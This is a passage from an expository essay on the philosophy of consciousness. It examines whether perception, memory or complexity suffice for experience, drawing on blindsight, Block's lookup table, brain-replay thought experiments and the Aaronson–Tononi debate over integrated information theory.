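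Researchers have looked for evidence that depends less on what patients say. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, a recent study of people with this kind of blindness, reports that eye measurements often reflect whether a patient is aware of something. Such measurements might reveal an experience that a cautious patient hesitates to mention. But researchers first have to rely on reports to find out which eye signals go with awareness, and the study counts a vague sense of "something" as awareness even if it is nothing like seeing. Phillips argues in *Better methods won't achieve consensus* that better measurements alone won't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness. The elephant example supports his argument, since we couldn't tell from any record of GY's answers which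 threshold was high.

### Masked and interrupted vision

People with undamaged brains also respond to things they say they haven't seen. In 1998, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues flashed a number for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, which masked it, then showed a second number that was easy to see. People judged more quickly whether the second number was above or below five when the masked number was on the same side of five. Discover's *What You See Is What You Don't* describes another experiment, in which Tony Ro used a magnetic pulse to disrupt the visual cortex of ten people for a split second while a computer showed them coloured discs or bars. They were not aware of seeing anything, but they were right about the colour or the orientation 75 to 80% of the time.

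These results raise the same question about cautious reports. Megan Peters and Lau tried to avoid it by replacing reports with bets. People saw two intervals, only one of which contained a masked striped patch, and guessed which way the stripes tilted in each. They then bet on the guess they trusted more. If the patch had influenced their guesses without producing any experience, they should have guessed the tilt better than chance but been unable to tell which guess to bet on. Brogaard and Gatzia explain that the gap between guessing and betting was no larger than an ideal observer would show, so Peters and Lau found no evidence of unconscious perception.

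Masking experiments often find that the masked pictures have no effect on behaviour. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* notes that this could mean unconscious perception is very limited, or only that the experimenters masked the pictures too heavily. Heavy masking could remove the experience by removing most of the signal. GY is therefore more useful for testing whether perception is sufficient for experience, because he could still do so much on trials where he reported no experience.

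If GY has no experience on those trials, and if judging a direction of movement counts as perceiving it, then perception is not even naturally sufficient for experience. Brogaard and Gatzia say that the judgement counts because his visual system categorises the signal. Someone who reserves the word "perception" for information that a person can use freely might disagree. If Phillips is right, GY is not a counterexample, but we can't infer anything about cameras from that, since perceiving might always come with experience in people because of something else about them.

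### Representations that serve a mind

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Michael Tye believed that to have an experience is to represent the world in a particular way. An obvious objection is that photographs represent scenes and speedometers represent speeds without experiencing anything, so both philosophers added conditions meant to exclude such objects.

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske said that a system represents a property if it has the function of indicating it. A speedometer represents a car's speed, even when it is broken and shows the wrong speed, because its function is to indicate speed. But it has that function only because engineers gave it one, and Dretske required the functions behind experience to be natural, like those our eyes acquired through evolution. He also required the representation to serve a cognitive system that can use the information to form beliefs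 and learn. A speedometer provides information to a driver, who forms the beliefs. This second requirement matters for our own bodies too, because receptors in our arteries evolved to indicate blood pressure, and they help regulate it, yet we don't feel it rise and fall.

The requirement of a natural function implies that an exact duplicate of you, formed by chance when lightning struck a swamp, would have no experiences. The duplicate would talk and wince like you, but its eyes would have no evolutionary history and so no natural function. Dretske accepted this conclusion, though many philosophers find it harder to believe than his theory.

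Tye, in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), put more weight on how a representation can affect the rest of the system. Its content must be "poised", meaning that it is available to directly affect the system's beliefs and desires. It must also be nonconceptual, so that you can see a shade of red without having a concept of it. The speedometer fails because it has no beliefs for its reading to affect. Tye also used the first condition to explain blindsight, arguing that the patients don't believe their guesses. GY's willingness to bet money on his answers complicates this explanation. But believing that he usually guesses well is different from believing that this particular spot moved upwards, and only the second belief would come directly from what was in front of him.

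A camera could be wired to a controller that opens a car park barrier whenever a program finds a car in the picture. Dretske could deny that this system has experience because people gave the camera its function. It's less clear what he should say if the program had developed through a long process of random variation and selection, with nobody choosing what each part was for. Tye doesn't need to ask where the function came from, so he would ask whether the controller has beliefs.

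McCarthy might have said that the barrier believes a car is waiting. If it does, the camera's picture is poised to affect a belief, and it contains detail for which the controller has no concepts. The barrier would then seem to meet Tye's conditions, and it would be the kind of simple device that Shevlin expects critics to find. By Bennett's stricter test the barrier has no beliefs, because a single mechanism explains every time it opens. Tye can avoid the counterexample by requiring richer beliefs than McCarthy does, but then he has to say how much richer, as functionalists do with the thermostat.

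### Schubert's sensory mimics

Blindsight patients perform much worse than sighted people at most things. In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert (2025) therefore imagines "sensory mimics", people who lack all experience in one sense but do much better than blindsight patients. Bob is deaf and wears glasses that display everything people say to him, along with descriptions of other sounds, so he can chat normally and remark on a noisy motorbike or a favourite song on the radio. Alice is blind, and her glasses play quiet descriptions of the scene into her ears, so she can greet a friend and ask about her new hairdo. Charlene can't feel pain. She wears a suit that warns her through earbuds about burns and blows, and she cries "Ow, my leg!" because it efficiently tells people what has happened. None of the three need be lying, but Alice would probably admit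 to having no visual sensations if asked by someone who knew she was blind.

Schubert concludes that we can't tell from outward behaviour which sensory experiences someone has. He also argues that the location of the processing, outside Bob's skull, can't matter. If surgeons moved the sound processors into Bob's brain and the words still reached him through his eyes, he would still hear nothing. In Schubert's view, Bob lacks a link between the description and the stream of sound it came from. When you look at a mug, you have a detailed, constantly updated model of its surface, not just the word "mug", and you can go back to any point on it to look for a chip or a stain.

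The mimics are conscious people who see or hear their descriptions, so they don't show that a system could use all this information without any experience. They also differ from us in what they can do. Alice could learn that a sunset was lurid, but she couldn't run her attention along the edge of a cloud and notice something the glasses had left out. Functionalists can say that this is why she lacks visual experience. Tye can also answer that the information from the glasses affects Alice's beliefs about the scene but reaches her in words, so its content is conceptual.

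Schubert applies his idea to robots. He describes an existing system that labels about 200 points on a chair and about 100 on a cushion according to the object they belong to, which is close to the link he has in mind. But the system can't search the scene for arbitrary details, as you can with the mug. He thinks robots with a fuller version might have experiences. He also thinks engineers could build capable robots that have no experiences, by giving them only descriptions. He says that even a robot whose damage sensors fed a detailed model of its body would only possibly feel pain.

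## Memory: the hard drive, the lookup table and the recording

A hard drive can store years of photographs and retrieve any of them instantly, but few people think it remembers the events they show. Writers on consciousness often use this example, though the argument has no standard version. In one early informal version, a high-resolution camera records to a hard disk, and the system uses everything already on the disk to calculate where to store each new piece of data. The disk's behavior therefore depends on its whole past, but it presumably feels nothing.

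Suppose a memory is a state that is produced by a past event, outlasts it, and can be retrieved later. A photograph stored on a disk fits this definition. If having memories were sufficient for experience, the disk would have experiences. Anyone who denies that it does must either give up the claim that memory is sufficient or require a richer kind of memory.

Like the thermostat argument, this one relies on an intuition about a device. We can avoid that by looking at our own memories. You know that pomegranates are red even while you are thinking of something else (Schwitzgebel's example), so a memory need not itself be an experience. Dreamless sleep supports a stronger conclusion, because you keep your memories through it. If dreamless sleep involves no experience, a whole system can have memories without experience.

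Still, a disk in a drawer and a sleeping person do little with what they have stored. Perhaps memory guarantees experience only in a system that acts on it.

### The lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that does little more than act on its memory. A team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one person always replies sensibly. When you type a sentence, A, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If you reply with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It also appears to remember what you tell it. If you mention that your sister is called Ruth and ask for her name forty minutes later, it answers correctly, because you said "Ruth" in every conversation that still matches.

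Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it shows belongs to its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary. By intelligence he means thought or reason, not experience. It doesn't follow from the machine's inability to think that it feels nothing, though most people who deny that it thinks will also deny that it feels. Block's argument doesn't rule out flashes of experience like the ones Chalmers considered for the thermostat.

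Nobody could build the machine. Schwitzgebel works out the size of a table for a short conversation in Chinese, in which a person enters one character a second for five minutes, choosing from 3,000 characters. There are 3,000 possibilities for the first second, 3,000 × 3,000 for the first two, and so on for 300 seconds:

3,000^300 = 10^(300 × log₁₀ 3,000) ≈ 10^(300 × 3.477) ≈ 10^1,043 entries.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so the table would fill about 10^963 universes if each atom held one entry. Block himself estimates that an hour of English allows 10^1,500 conversations, based on 100 sentences with 10^15 meaningful possibilities each. He suggests ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but acknowledges that they only postpone the problem. A table for five minutes of conversation using those 850 words, typed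 at one word a second, would still need about 10^879 entries.

Block doesn't think this matters, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his machine only has to be logically possible. But such a table can show that memory and sensible behaviour aren't naturally sufficient for experience only if the laws of nature allow it to exist. Schwitzgebel also doubts that our intuitions, which developed around ordinary objects, are reliable for something so enormous.

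Block concludes that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ mentally because of what goes on inside them. This contradicts behaviourism, but functionalists can accept it, since they define mental states partly by their relations to one another. If you ask the lookup-table machine how its burnt hand feels, it may type a convincing complaint. But it has no state that fills the role of pain, because it only tracks its place in the conversation and looks up the next line.

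Block points out that functionalists sometimes defend odd cases, such as a robot run from inside by a crowd of little people, by saying that hidden differences can't matter if they never affect behaviour. Functionalists who accept the moral and reject the lookup table can't use this defence. The reply about inner states isn't open to every functionalist either. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes a version, Boundary Canonical Functionalism, that treats a large enough table as equivalent to the original system if everything at the system's boundary is the same.

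*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's moral altogether and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious limit is that the machine has nothing left to say after an hour. Block replies that people run out too, since nobody could last through a five-hundred-year conversation. You could answer that a person with unlimited memory and patience could go on for ever, but that describes the person's inner workings, as Block said we would have to do.

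### Replaying a brain

Block's lookup table has answers even to questions that nobody asks, but nothing like a person's brain activity goes on inside it. A recording of a brain could reproduce that activity exactly, but it couldn't respond to anything new. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, ask whether playing back such a recording would also bring back the experience.

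In the thought experiment, a woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while equipment records every electrical impulse in every neuron of her brain. Later, voltage clamps replay the recording in the same neurons by injecting whatever current is needed to hold each one at its recorded voltage, which overrides any signals from other neurons. The neurons that control her hand fire as they did before, so she presses the button again. The question is whether she also sees green during the replay.

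If she doesn't experience green during the replay, experience must depend on something besides the firing of neurons, because the firing is the same both times. If she does, the experimenters then block her synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. This doesn't change the firing, because the clamp already controls it. Next, surgeons take out her visual cortex, keep it alive and play its part of the recording into it. They could keep cutting until her neurons lay miles apart, each still firing as it did in the recording. Someone who thinks that experience depends only on the firing has to say that there is still an experience of green.

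Theories of consciousness differ on when the experience would stop. According to *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, IIT implies that the woman's experience stops at the first step, because her neurons no longer influence one another. If experience depends on the brain's electromagnetic field, it may last until the surgeons move her visual cortex, which changes the field. Global workspace theory and higher-order theory, as usually stated, do not rule out experience in the scattered brain.

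Defenders of these theories could also require that the neurons cause one another to fire. Gidon and colleagues ask whether there is any reason for this requirement except to avoid the scattered brain. They note that a heart would still pump blood if you replayed the activity of every muscle cell in it, even though the cells no longer affected one another.

Workspace theorists can reasonably reply that the heart moves blood no matter what makes its muscle contract, but a broadcast requires one process to send something and others to receive it. If you record the two halves of a telephone call and play them in separate rooms, the two machines aren't having a conversation, even with perfect timing, because neither receives anything from the other.

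A person can answer yes at every step without attributing experience to the recording, which might sit on a disk for years before anyone plays it. The firing of the neurons supposedly brings back the experience, so the thought experiment does not support the idea that storage is enough for experience.

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a version in which the neurons do affect one another. All five neurons in their model fired in response to green light, but only one fired in response to red or blue. They recorded the response to green and then presented the green light again with the clamp switched on. Because every neuron's activity already matched the recording, the clamp injected no current, and the neurons drove one another just as they would have with the clamp off. But if the light had been red, the clamp would have forced the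 neurons to respond as they had to green, so it removed all the alternatives without changing anything that happened.

This is awkward for computational functionalists. Which computation a system carries out depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs, so on their view switching on the clamp changes the computation and should change the experience, even though the clamp does nothing to the brain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) traces the general problem to work by the philosopher Colin Klein. Computation depends on what could have happened, but consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. For example, if someone locks the door without your noticing while you are reading, you can no longer leave, but reading feels the same.

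In 1989, Tim Maudlin raised a related puzzle with a machine in which the only difference was in idle parts. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* responds with a test for whether a part belongs to a system, and idle parts fail it. So the idle clamp would presumably not belong to the brain's computation, and the experience of green would continue. The test also excludes a bare replay, because it has too few alternatives. Under IIT, however, even the idle clamp would greatly reduce consciousness, because Φ depends on what the neurons could do to one another. Gidon and colleagues explain that a brain could have a high Φ even while all its neurons were silent.

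### Memory without awareness

In people with amnesia, memories can affect behaviour without any feeling of remembering. In 1953, surgeons treating Henry Molaison for epilepsy removed much of his hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner later had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of doing it before. In 1970, Elizabeth Warrington and Lawrence Weiskrantz found that amnesic patients were poor at recognising words they had recently read. But when the patients saw only fragments or first letters of the words, they came up with them about as often as other people did. Psychologists call this effect of earlier exposure priming.

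These patients were awake and experienced the words both times, but they did not experience remembering them. Researchers who want to know whether memory can work without any experience have to study unconscious people.

Katlowitz, Cash and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*, recorded hippocampal activity in patients under general anaesthesia. The patients heard a series of tones with occasional odd ones. Particle.news' *Under Anesthesia, the Human Hippocampus Parses Language and Anticipates Words* reports that the seven patients' neurons responded more and more distinctly to the odd tones over ten minutes. The researchers also played short stories. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain*, firing patterns distinguished nouns, verbs and adjectives, and could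 predict the next words in a sentence.

The 2025 version of the work has "learning" in its title, while the version published in *Nature*, *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus* (2026), uses "plasticity". "Plasticity" is safer because neurons can change their responses over ten minutes without storing anything that lasts until the patient wakes up. The hippocampus also picks up patterns in sound without much effort from the listener. *Direct brain recordings reveal implicit encoding of structure in random auditory streams* found that the hippocampus tracked how likely one tone was to follow another in people who were just listening.

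The evidence of lasting memory is better in rats. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Propofol General Anesthesia on Olfactory Relearning*, exposed rats to an unfamiliar smell under propofol, the anaesthetic the human patients also received. A gene associated with learning still switched on in the smell areas of the rats' brains. When the rats met the same smell again while awake, the gene responded less strongly and they had more trouble learning the smell. The first encounter must have left a trace that affected them later.

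None of this proves that the people or the rats had no experience under the anaesthetic. Lindsay, Adapa and colleagues explain in *The amnesic effects of propofol on functional connectivity in the hippocampus* (2025) that general anaesthetics impair memory formation as well as causing unconsciousness. A patient who felt something and forgot it would give the same report as one who had felt nothing. But if the patients had no experience, the recordings are stronger evidence than the hard drive, because they would show a human brain, which we know can have experiences, changing its responses and applying knowledge of language without experiencing anything.

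### Memory in use

Functionalists usually reply that a memory contributes to experience only when a system is using it. Schwitzgebel describes trying to recall the ancient Chinese philosophers. Some process finds the name "Zhuangzi" without also bringing to mind British prime ministers and dog breeds. You can then say the name, write it down, reason about the man or picture him. In global workspace theory, the memory becomes conscious because it is available for many purposes. A hard drive, by contrast, only supplies data to the rest of the computer.

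But using a memory can't be enough. Block's table uses a stored sentence every time it replies, and the anaesthetised patients' brains used stored knowledge of language to follow a story. A workspace theorist can say that the memory was used too locally in both cases. Propofol typically causes unconsciousness by interrupting high-level communication in the brain, according to Nautilus' *Your Brain Can Learn Things When You're Unconscious*, which fits that reply. If so, the broadcast guarantees experience, and memory only supplies something to broadcast. Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, but he was plainly conscious for the fifty-five years he lived after his operation.

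Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect experience with learning rather than storage. As Schwitzgebel explains, they distinguish limited from open-ended learning. A sea hare, a large sea slug, can learn to withdraw its gills at a gentle prod if the prod has often come with a shock, but it can learn only a small range of such links. Octopuses can learn to unscrew jars for food, and bees can learn to pull strings to reach sugar water, sometimes by watching other bees. Ginsburg and Jablonka call this open-ended ability unlimited associative learning. They find it in animals that also have seven features they consider jointly sufficient for experience, including integrating the senses, finding things good or bad, and distinguishing one's own body from its surroundings.

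In their theory, this kind of learning is a sign that an animal has the seven features, so it needn't produce experience itself. They allow that animals with only limited learning might have experiences, and that a robot with unlimited associative learning might have none if it lacked some further biological feature, which they don't specify. The caution about robots makes sense, because a sign that is reliable among animals may fail elsewhere. If you taught Block's table a new word, it would use the word correctly for the rest of the hour, because the programmers had listed conversations in which someone does that. It would appear to learn, although nothing in the table would change. This problem doesn't arise in studies of bees, because a bee's brain couldn't hold such a table.

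Brian Tomasik (2014) argues that a laptop deserves to be called marginally sentient, and several of his reasons concern memory. A computer's working memory needs constant electrical activity to keep its contents, much as some short-term memories in the brain depend on neurons that keep firing. Its hard disk keeps data with the power off, as the connections between neurons can preserve a memory after the activity stops. Log files are a simple record of past episodes. Computers also have a rudimentary form of priming, because after one program has read a piece of data, another can often read it faster. Tomasik admits that priming in people usually speeds up access to related information, not the same information, and suggests that a web browser that loads linked pages in advance is a closer match.

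Tomasik thinks people overlook the sentience of computers partly because they understand how computers work. He suggests that an explorer from 1750 who found a running laptop in the Amazon rainforest would be astonished at what the creature could do. He also mentions two reasons for doubt. Engineers can make a machine seem sentient when little is going on inside it, and animals are more likely than computers to have any ingredient crucial to sentience that science has missed, because they share our ancestry and brain chemistry.

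Even if Tomasik is right, it doesn't follow that memory is sufficient for experience. His case rests on how many parts of a mind a computer combines, including attention, goals and a way of monitoring itself, and a hard drive on a shelf has almost none of them. His comparisons also leave open which similarities matter. Someone who thinks experience comes in degrees and grows with each added part may grant the laptop a little experience. But someone who thinks experience depends on a broadcast or on living cells can accept everything Tomasik says about log files and still think the laptop feels nothing.

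## Complexity and integration: large networks and grids of logic gates

Tomasik's laptop combines many more abilities than a hard drive does. Some people suppose that brains have experiences simply because they are so complex. But "complex" can mean that a system has many parts, that it can be in many different states, or that its parts affect one another so much that you can't divide it without losing something. Tononi calls this dependence among the parts "integration" and bases his theory on it.

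### Many parts, many states

If ten billion neurons were connected in a single line, each linked only to its neighbours, a signal starting at one end would pass along the line from neuron to neuron. The line would have more than half as many neurons as the human cerebral cortex, but most people would not expect it to experience anything. If they are right, a huge number of neurons is not enough for experience.

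The cerebellum, at the back of the brain beneath the cortex, is a less fanciful example. It has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times the 16 billion in the cortex, yet people who lack one still have experiences. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman with dizziness and nausea whose scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not spoken clearly until she was six or walked until she was seven, and she was still unsteady on her feet. But she could describe her symptoms like any other patient. Widespread damage to the cortex, by contrast, can leave a person with no sign of consciousness.

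A case like this shows only that people don't need a cerebellum for the experiences they report. A cerebellum might have experiences of its own that the person doesn't know about.

In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers suggests that complexity never matters in itself, only through the role it plays in a system. Living things, for example, have to be complex to adapt and reproduce. If experience requires complexity, complexity must make some further property possible, and a theory has to specify that property. A large variety of states doesn't seem to be the right property, because a camera has that too. Tononi proposes variety combined with integration.

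### Measuring complexity in patients

Doctors can get some idea of a brain's complexity and integration from its response to a magnetic pulse. They hold a coil against the scalp, send a pulse into the cortex, and record the electrical response with electrodes across the head. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response usually stays near the coil and looks much the same at every electrode. In people who are awake, it spreads further and varies more from place to place. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures this difference. A computer compresses the record of the response, and the less the record shrinks, the closer the score is to 1.

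In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been having experiences, some of them awake and others just roused from sleep or anaesthesia. A cut-off of 0.31 perfectly separated the people who reported experiences from those who reported none. They then applied it to patients with severe brain injuries. Of 38 patients who showed slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the cut-off. So did nine of 43 patients who were awake but showed no such signs.

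Those nine patients may have had experiences that they could not express, and doctors have good reason to take that possibility seriously. But that doesn't show that a high score guarantees experience in every system. Casarotto and colleagues set the cut-off using reports from people, all of whom had a human brain and whatever else experience requires. An engineer could probably design a circuit that responds to every pulse with a varied, widespread pattern and so scores highly too, but nobody could check its score against a report that we had independent reason to trust.

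These results also do not favour IIT in particular. Barrett and colleagues point out that the results fit other theories, such as global workspace theory, about as well. They compare PCI to gross domestic product, which economists use as a rough guide to living standards even though no formula connects the two. PCI is likewise a proxy for the quantity that IIT is about, and nobody knows how far the two might differ.

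### How Tononi defines Φ

That quantity is Φ, and *An information integration theory of consciousness* gives it an exact definition. Take a group of units, such as neurons or logic gates, and divide it into two parts, A and B. Replace A's outputs with random ones, so that every combination is equally likely, and see how much B's response varies as a result. If A's outputs can make B respond in eight equally likely ways, the effective information from A to B is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If B does the same thing whatever A does, the effective information is zero. Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

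EI(A⇄B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The total depends on where you make the cut, and Tononi looks for the cut across which the least information passes. A single unit can never exchange much with the rest because it has few states, so he divides each total by the most information that the smaller part could carry. Φ is the total, before division, at the cut where this ratio is lowest.

A complex is a group of units that has a Φ above zero and is not part of a larger group with a higher Φ. In Tononi's theory, complexes are what have experiences, and a complex with a higher Φ is more conscious. The camera's sensor has a Φ of zero because its photodiodes are unconnected.

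Tononi used computer simulations to find out which networks have a high Φ. The highest value, 74 bits, came from networks in which each unit had its own pattern of connections but could reach every other unit by some route. Φ fell considerably when he gave all the units the same pattern or broke the network into small modules. In a network of three modules with eight units each, every module formed its own complex with a Φ of only 20 bits, and adding more modules would not have raised it. He thinks the cerebellum is like this, because its patches work almost independently. That would explain why its many neurons contribute so little to our experience.

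Cerullo replies that his trivial theory about information in loops explains the cerebellum equally well, because separate modules are no better suited to long loops than to integration. He also suggests a simpler explanation: the cerebellum helps coordinate movement, while other parts of the brain handle the functions most closely tied to consciousness, such as attention and planning.

### Aaronson's counterexample

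Even if Φ picks out the right parts of the brain, it might be high in other things that have no experience. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a system that only multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix. Engineers use this kind of matrix in error-correcting codes, which let a DVD player recover the data from a scratched disc.

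A version with four units is small enough to work through by hand. The units hold the numbers a, b, c and d, each a whole number from 0 to 10. At each step, units 1 and 2 change to the remainder when a + b + c + d is divided by 11, and units 3 and 4 change to the remainder when a + 2b + 4c + 8d is divided by 11. If the units hold 3, 1, 0 and 2, for example, the sums are 6 and 21, and 21 leaves a remainder of 10, so the units next hold 6, 6, 10 and 10. In matrix form, the first two rows are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the last two are (1, 2, 4, 8).

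Suppose we separate units 1 and 2 from units 3 and 4, then give units 1 and 2 random numbers and leave the others alone. Unit 3 is equally likely to change to any of 11 numbers, but unit 4 always changes to the same number as unit 3, so the pair can respond in only 11 ways. The effective information from the first pair to the second is therefore log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. It is the same in the other direction, for a total of 2 log₂ 11, or about 6.9 bits.

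If you instead separate units 1 and 3 from units 2 and 4, each side has one copy of each row. The two units on a side no longer have to match, so they can respond in 11 × 11 = 121 ways, and the total doubles to 13.8 bits. There are seven possible cuts altogether:

| Cut | Total (bits) | Total ÷ units in the smaller part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 | 13.8 | 6.9 |
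| 1 and 4 from 2 and 3 | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| Any one unit from the other three (four cuts) | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Aaronson divides by the number of units in the smaller part, which selects the same cut as Tononi's method when all units have the same number of possible states. The connection is weakest between the two matching pairs, so Φ is 6.9 bits.

For a system of n units, where n is a multiple of 4, each holding one of p numbers, the same construction gives

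Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

where p is a prime number sufficiently larger than n. Φ therefore grows without limit as you add units. With 10^14 units, which Aaronson thinks existing computers could manage, it would be over 2 × 10^15 bits. He argues that this is more than anyone could plausibly attribute to a human brain, although all the system does is multiply.

Aaronson repeated the rows because his first version had no definite Φ. If all four units in our example used different rows of the same kind, all seven cuts would tie at 6.9 bits per unit. Since the totals range from 6.9 to 13.8 bits, the definition would not determine which one is Φ. Repeating the rows breaks the tie by making the system less integrated. Aaronson took this as a sign that the definition was flawed.

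One objection is that a matrix is a mathematical object, whereas Tononi holds that only physical circuits have a Φ. In a real circuit, each gate connects to a few others, not to billions. Aaronson replied that some error-correcting codes spread information just as widely even though each output depends on only a few inputs. Engineers can get a similar effect by wiring gates in a pattern called an expander graph, which needs only about three wires per gate. Aaronson didn't work out the Φ of such a circuit in detail, but he was confident that someone could build one with a very high Φ.

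The mathematician Timothy Gowers commented that Φ leaves out self-reflection, in which one process in the brain monitors and interrupts another. Aaronson agreed that self-reflection might be necessary for a high level of consciousness, but said he could easily write a program that simulated itself simulating itself, many levels deep, and nobody would call it conscious. He also accepted that a high Φ might be necessary for experience. Aaronson reports in *Integrated Information Theory* that Virgil Griffith, who had just spent six and a half years on IIT for his doctorate, agreed that Φ could be at most a necessary condition.

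### The conscious grid

Tononi replied within about a week, in an essay that Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, quotes and answers. He accepted that a large expander graph made of simple gates would be conscious and added that it didn't even need to be an expander. A flat square grid of XOR gates would do. (An XOR gate with two inputs is on when exactly one of them is on.)

Cutting a square grid of a million gates down the middle breaks about 1,000 connections, the square root of the number of gates. Φ is roughly proportional to the number of connections broken, so it keeps growing as the grid gets bigger. Cutting a line of gates breaks only one connection however long the line is, so its Φ stays tiny. On this measure, ten billion neurons arranged in a line would have almost no consciousness, but the same neurons arranged in a square might have a good deal.

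Tononi tried to make the conscious grid more believable by asking what it is like to look at a blank screen. You are aware of many locations at once, and you can see, without working it out, which are above or beside one another and which are close or far apart. He thinks something physical must account for these relations, and that a grid can do so because its units affect one another in a corresponding pattern. If he is right, the grid experiences empty space.

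Aaronson answered that a rope also looks structured. Some points on it are further left than others, and some lie between others, so by the same reasoning a line of gates should be conscious too. A reader of Aaronson's blog doubted that we are aware of so many relations at a glance, since people take in less when they see something for a split second than when they see it for longer.

Defenders of IIT have since developed the idea. *Of maps and grids* compares a grid with a network that guides the eyes to a target equally well but has no connections between neighbouring units. In IIT, only the grid has a structure that matches the space we experience. Barrett and colleagues describe similar work that links a one-way chain of units to the feeling that time is passing, so IIT may be able to accommodate the rope too.

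This might explain why visual experience is spread out in space, since parts of the visual cortex resemble grids. But it explains the form of the brain's experience by assuming that the brain has experience, so it gives no independent reason to think that a grid of gates on a bench has any. Chalmers had the same worry about Lloyd's networks.

### Can a theory overrule the clear cases?

Aaronson thought that IIT was refuted by its implication that the grid is conscious. He saw the theory as an attempt to solve what he called the Pretty-Hard Problem, which is to determine which physical systems are conscious without necessarily explaining why. Since no instrument detects experience, he thought the only real test of such a theory was whether it gets the clear cases right, such as that people are conscious when awake and that rocks, toasters and DVD players aren't.

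He compared Tononi to someone who invents a thermometer and announces that boiling water is colder than ice. Nobody would conclude that ice is hotter, because part of what we mean by "hot" is whatever boiling water has more of than ice does. Physicists could define temperature by the motion of molecules only because their definition matched everyone's judgment about such clear cases. People then trusted it in cases they had been unsure about.

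Tononi compared his opponents to people who found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth. Griffith added that Lord Kelvin's contemporaries might have found it odd that even the coldest thing they had touched contained plenty of heat. Aaronson replied that he could accept a little consciousness everywhere, but he objected to a theory that gives a grid of logic gates far more consciousness than a person and a line of the same gates almost none. He compared this to finding that an ice cube is hotter than the Sun but a popsicle is colder.

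Adam McKenty, a reader of Aaronson's blog, pointed out a weakness in the thermometer comparison. We can feel heat in many things, but each of us directly knows only our own experience. McKenty imagined people who had only felt heat in an electric kettle. They might be certain that a frying pan could never be hot, because it has no plug or switch. Our certainty that grids have no experience could be mistaken in the same way.

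Schwitzgebel's definition of experience also helps Tononi, because all its negative examples are things that happen in a person. On that definition, Tononi isn't misusing the word "conscious" when he applies it to a grid. He might still be wrong, and he needs a reason to think that the grid is conscious.

In a comment on Aaronson's first post, Chalmers distinguished a theory that matches our intuitions about which systems are conscious from a correct theory. He suggested that Tononi could appeal to introspection and to the simplicity of his principles. Aaronson asked what could convince him that a bag of potato chips was conscious. He said that if the thousand wisest people in the world told him so, he would conclude that they meant something else by "conscious".

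Another reader, Peli Grietzer, suggested an answer. Suppose a simple theory always let us calculate correctly from someone's brain activity exactly what they were experiencing, such as the smell of roses. If it also implied that potato chips had experiences, we would have some reason to believe they did. Aaronson agreed that this would be evidence, though he thought such a theory close to impossible. IIT is a long way from this standard. The work on space and time is an attempt to explain very general features of experience, and nobody has used the theory to predict a particular smell.

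### What the cerebellum can prove

Aaronson also accused Tononi of relying on a clear case himself. Tononi counted it in IIT's favour that the cerebellum has a low Φ, since scientists generally agree that it isn't conscious. But Aaronson said the cerebellum might have a rich consciousness of its own, which vanishes without the patient noticing when surgeons remove the cerebellum. Tononi can't treat the almost universal belief that the cerebellum isn't conscious as a fact if he dismisses the same belief about grids.

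A reader called Matt defended Tononi by separating two claims. The first is that the cerebellum plays no part in the consciousness a patient can report, which doctors can test by asking people who have lost their cerebellum. The second is that the cerebellum has no experiences at all, which nobody can check in this way. IIT is meant to identify the boundaries of a conscious system, so it passes a real test of the first claim if it places the cerebellum outside the system responsible for the patient's reported consciousness.

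Aaronson replied that the cerebellum's low Φ supports IIT only if we may conclude that the cerebellum is not conscious. That seems too strong, because IIT also predicts which parts of the brain belong to the same complex. If it had implied that the cerebellum belongs to the same complex as the cortex, losing the cerebellum should have made a big difference to what patients experience. But evidence about the boundaries of a complex doesn't show whether a high Φ guarantees experience. To show that, Tononi would need to know that things outside the main complex have little or no experience, and Aaronson's charge of inconsistency holds on that point.

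### IIT 4.0 and a ring of gates

The definition of Φ has changed since 2004. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives the current version and separates the question of which systems are conscious from how conscious they are.

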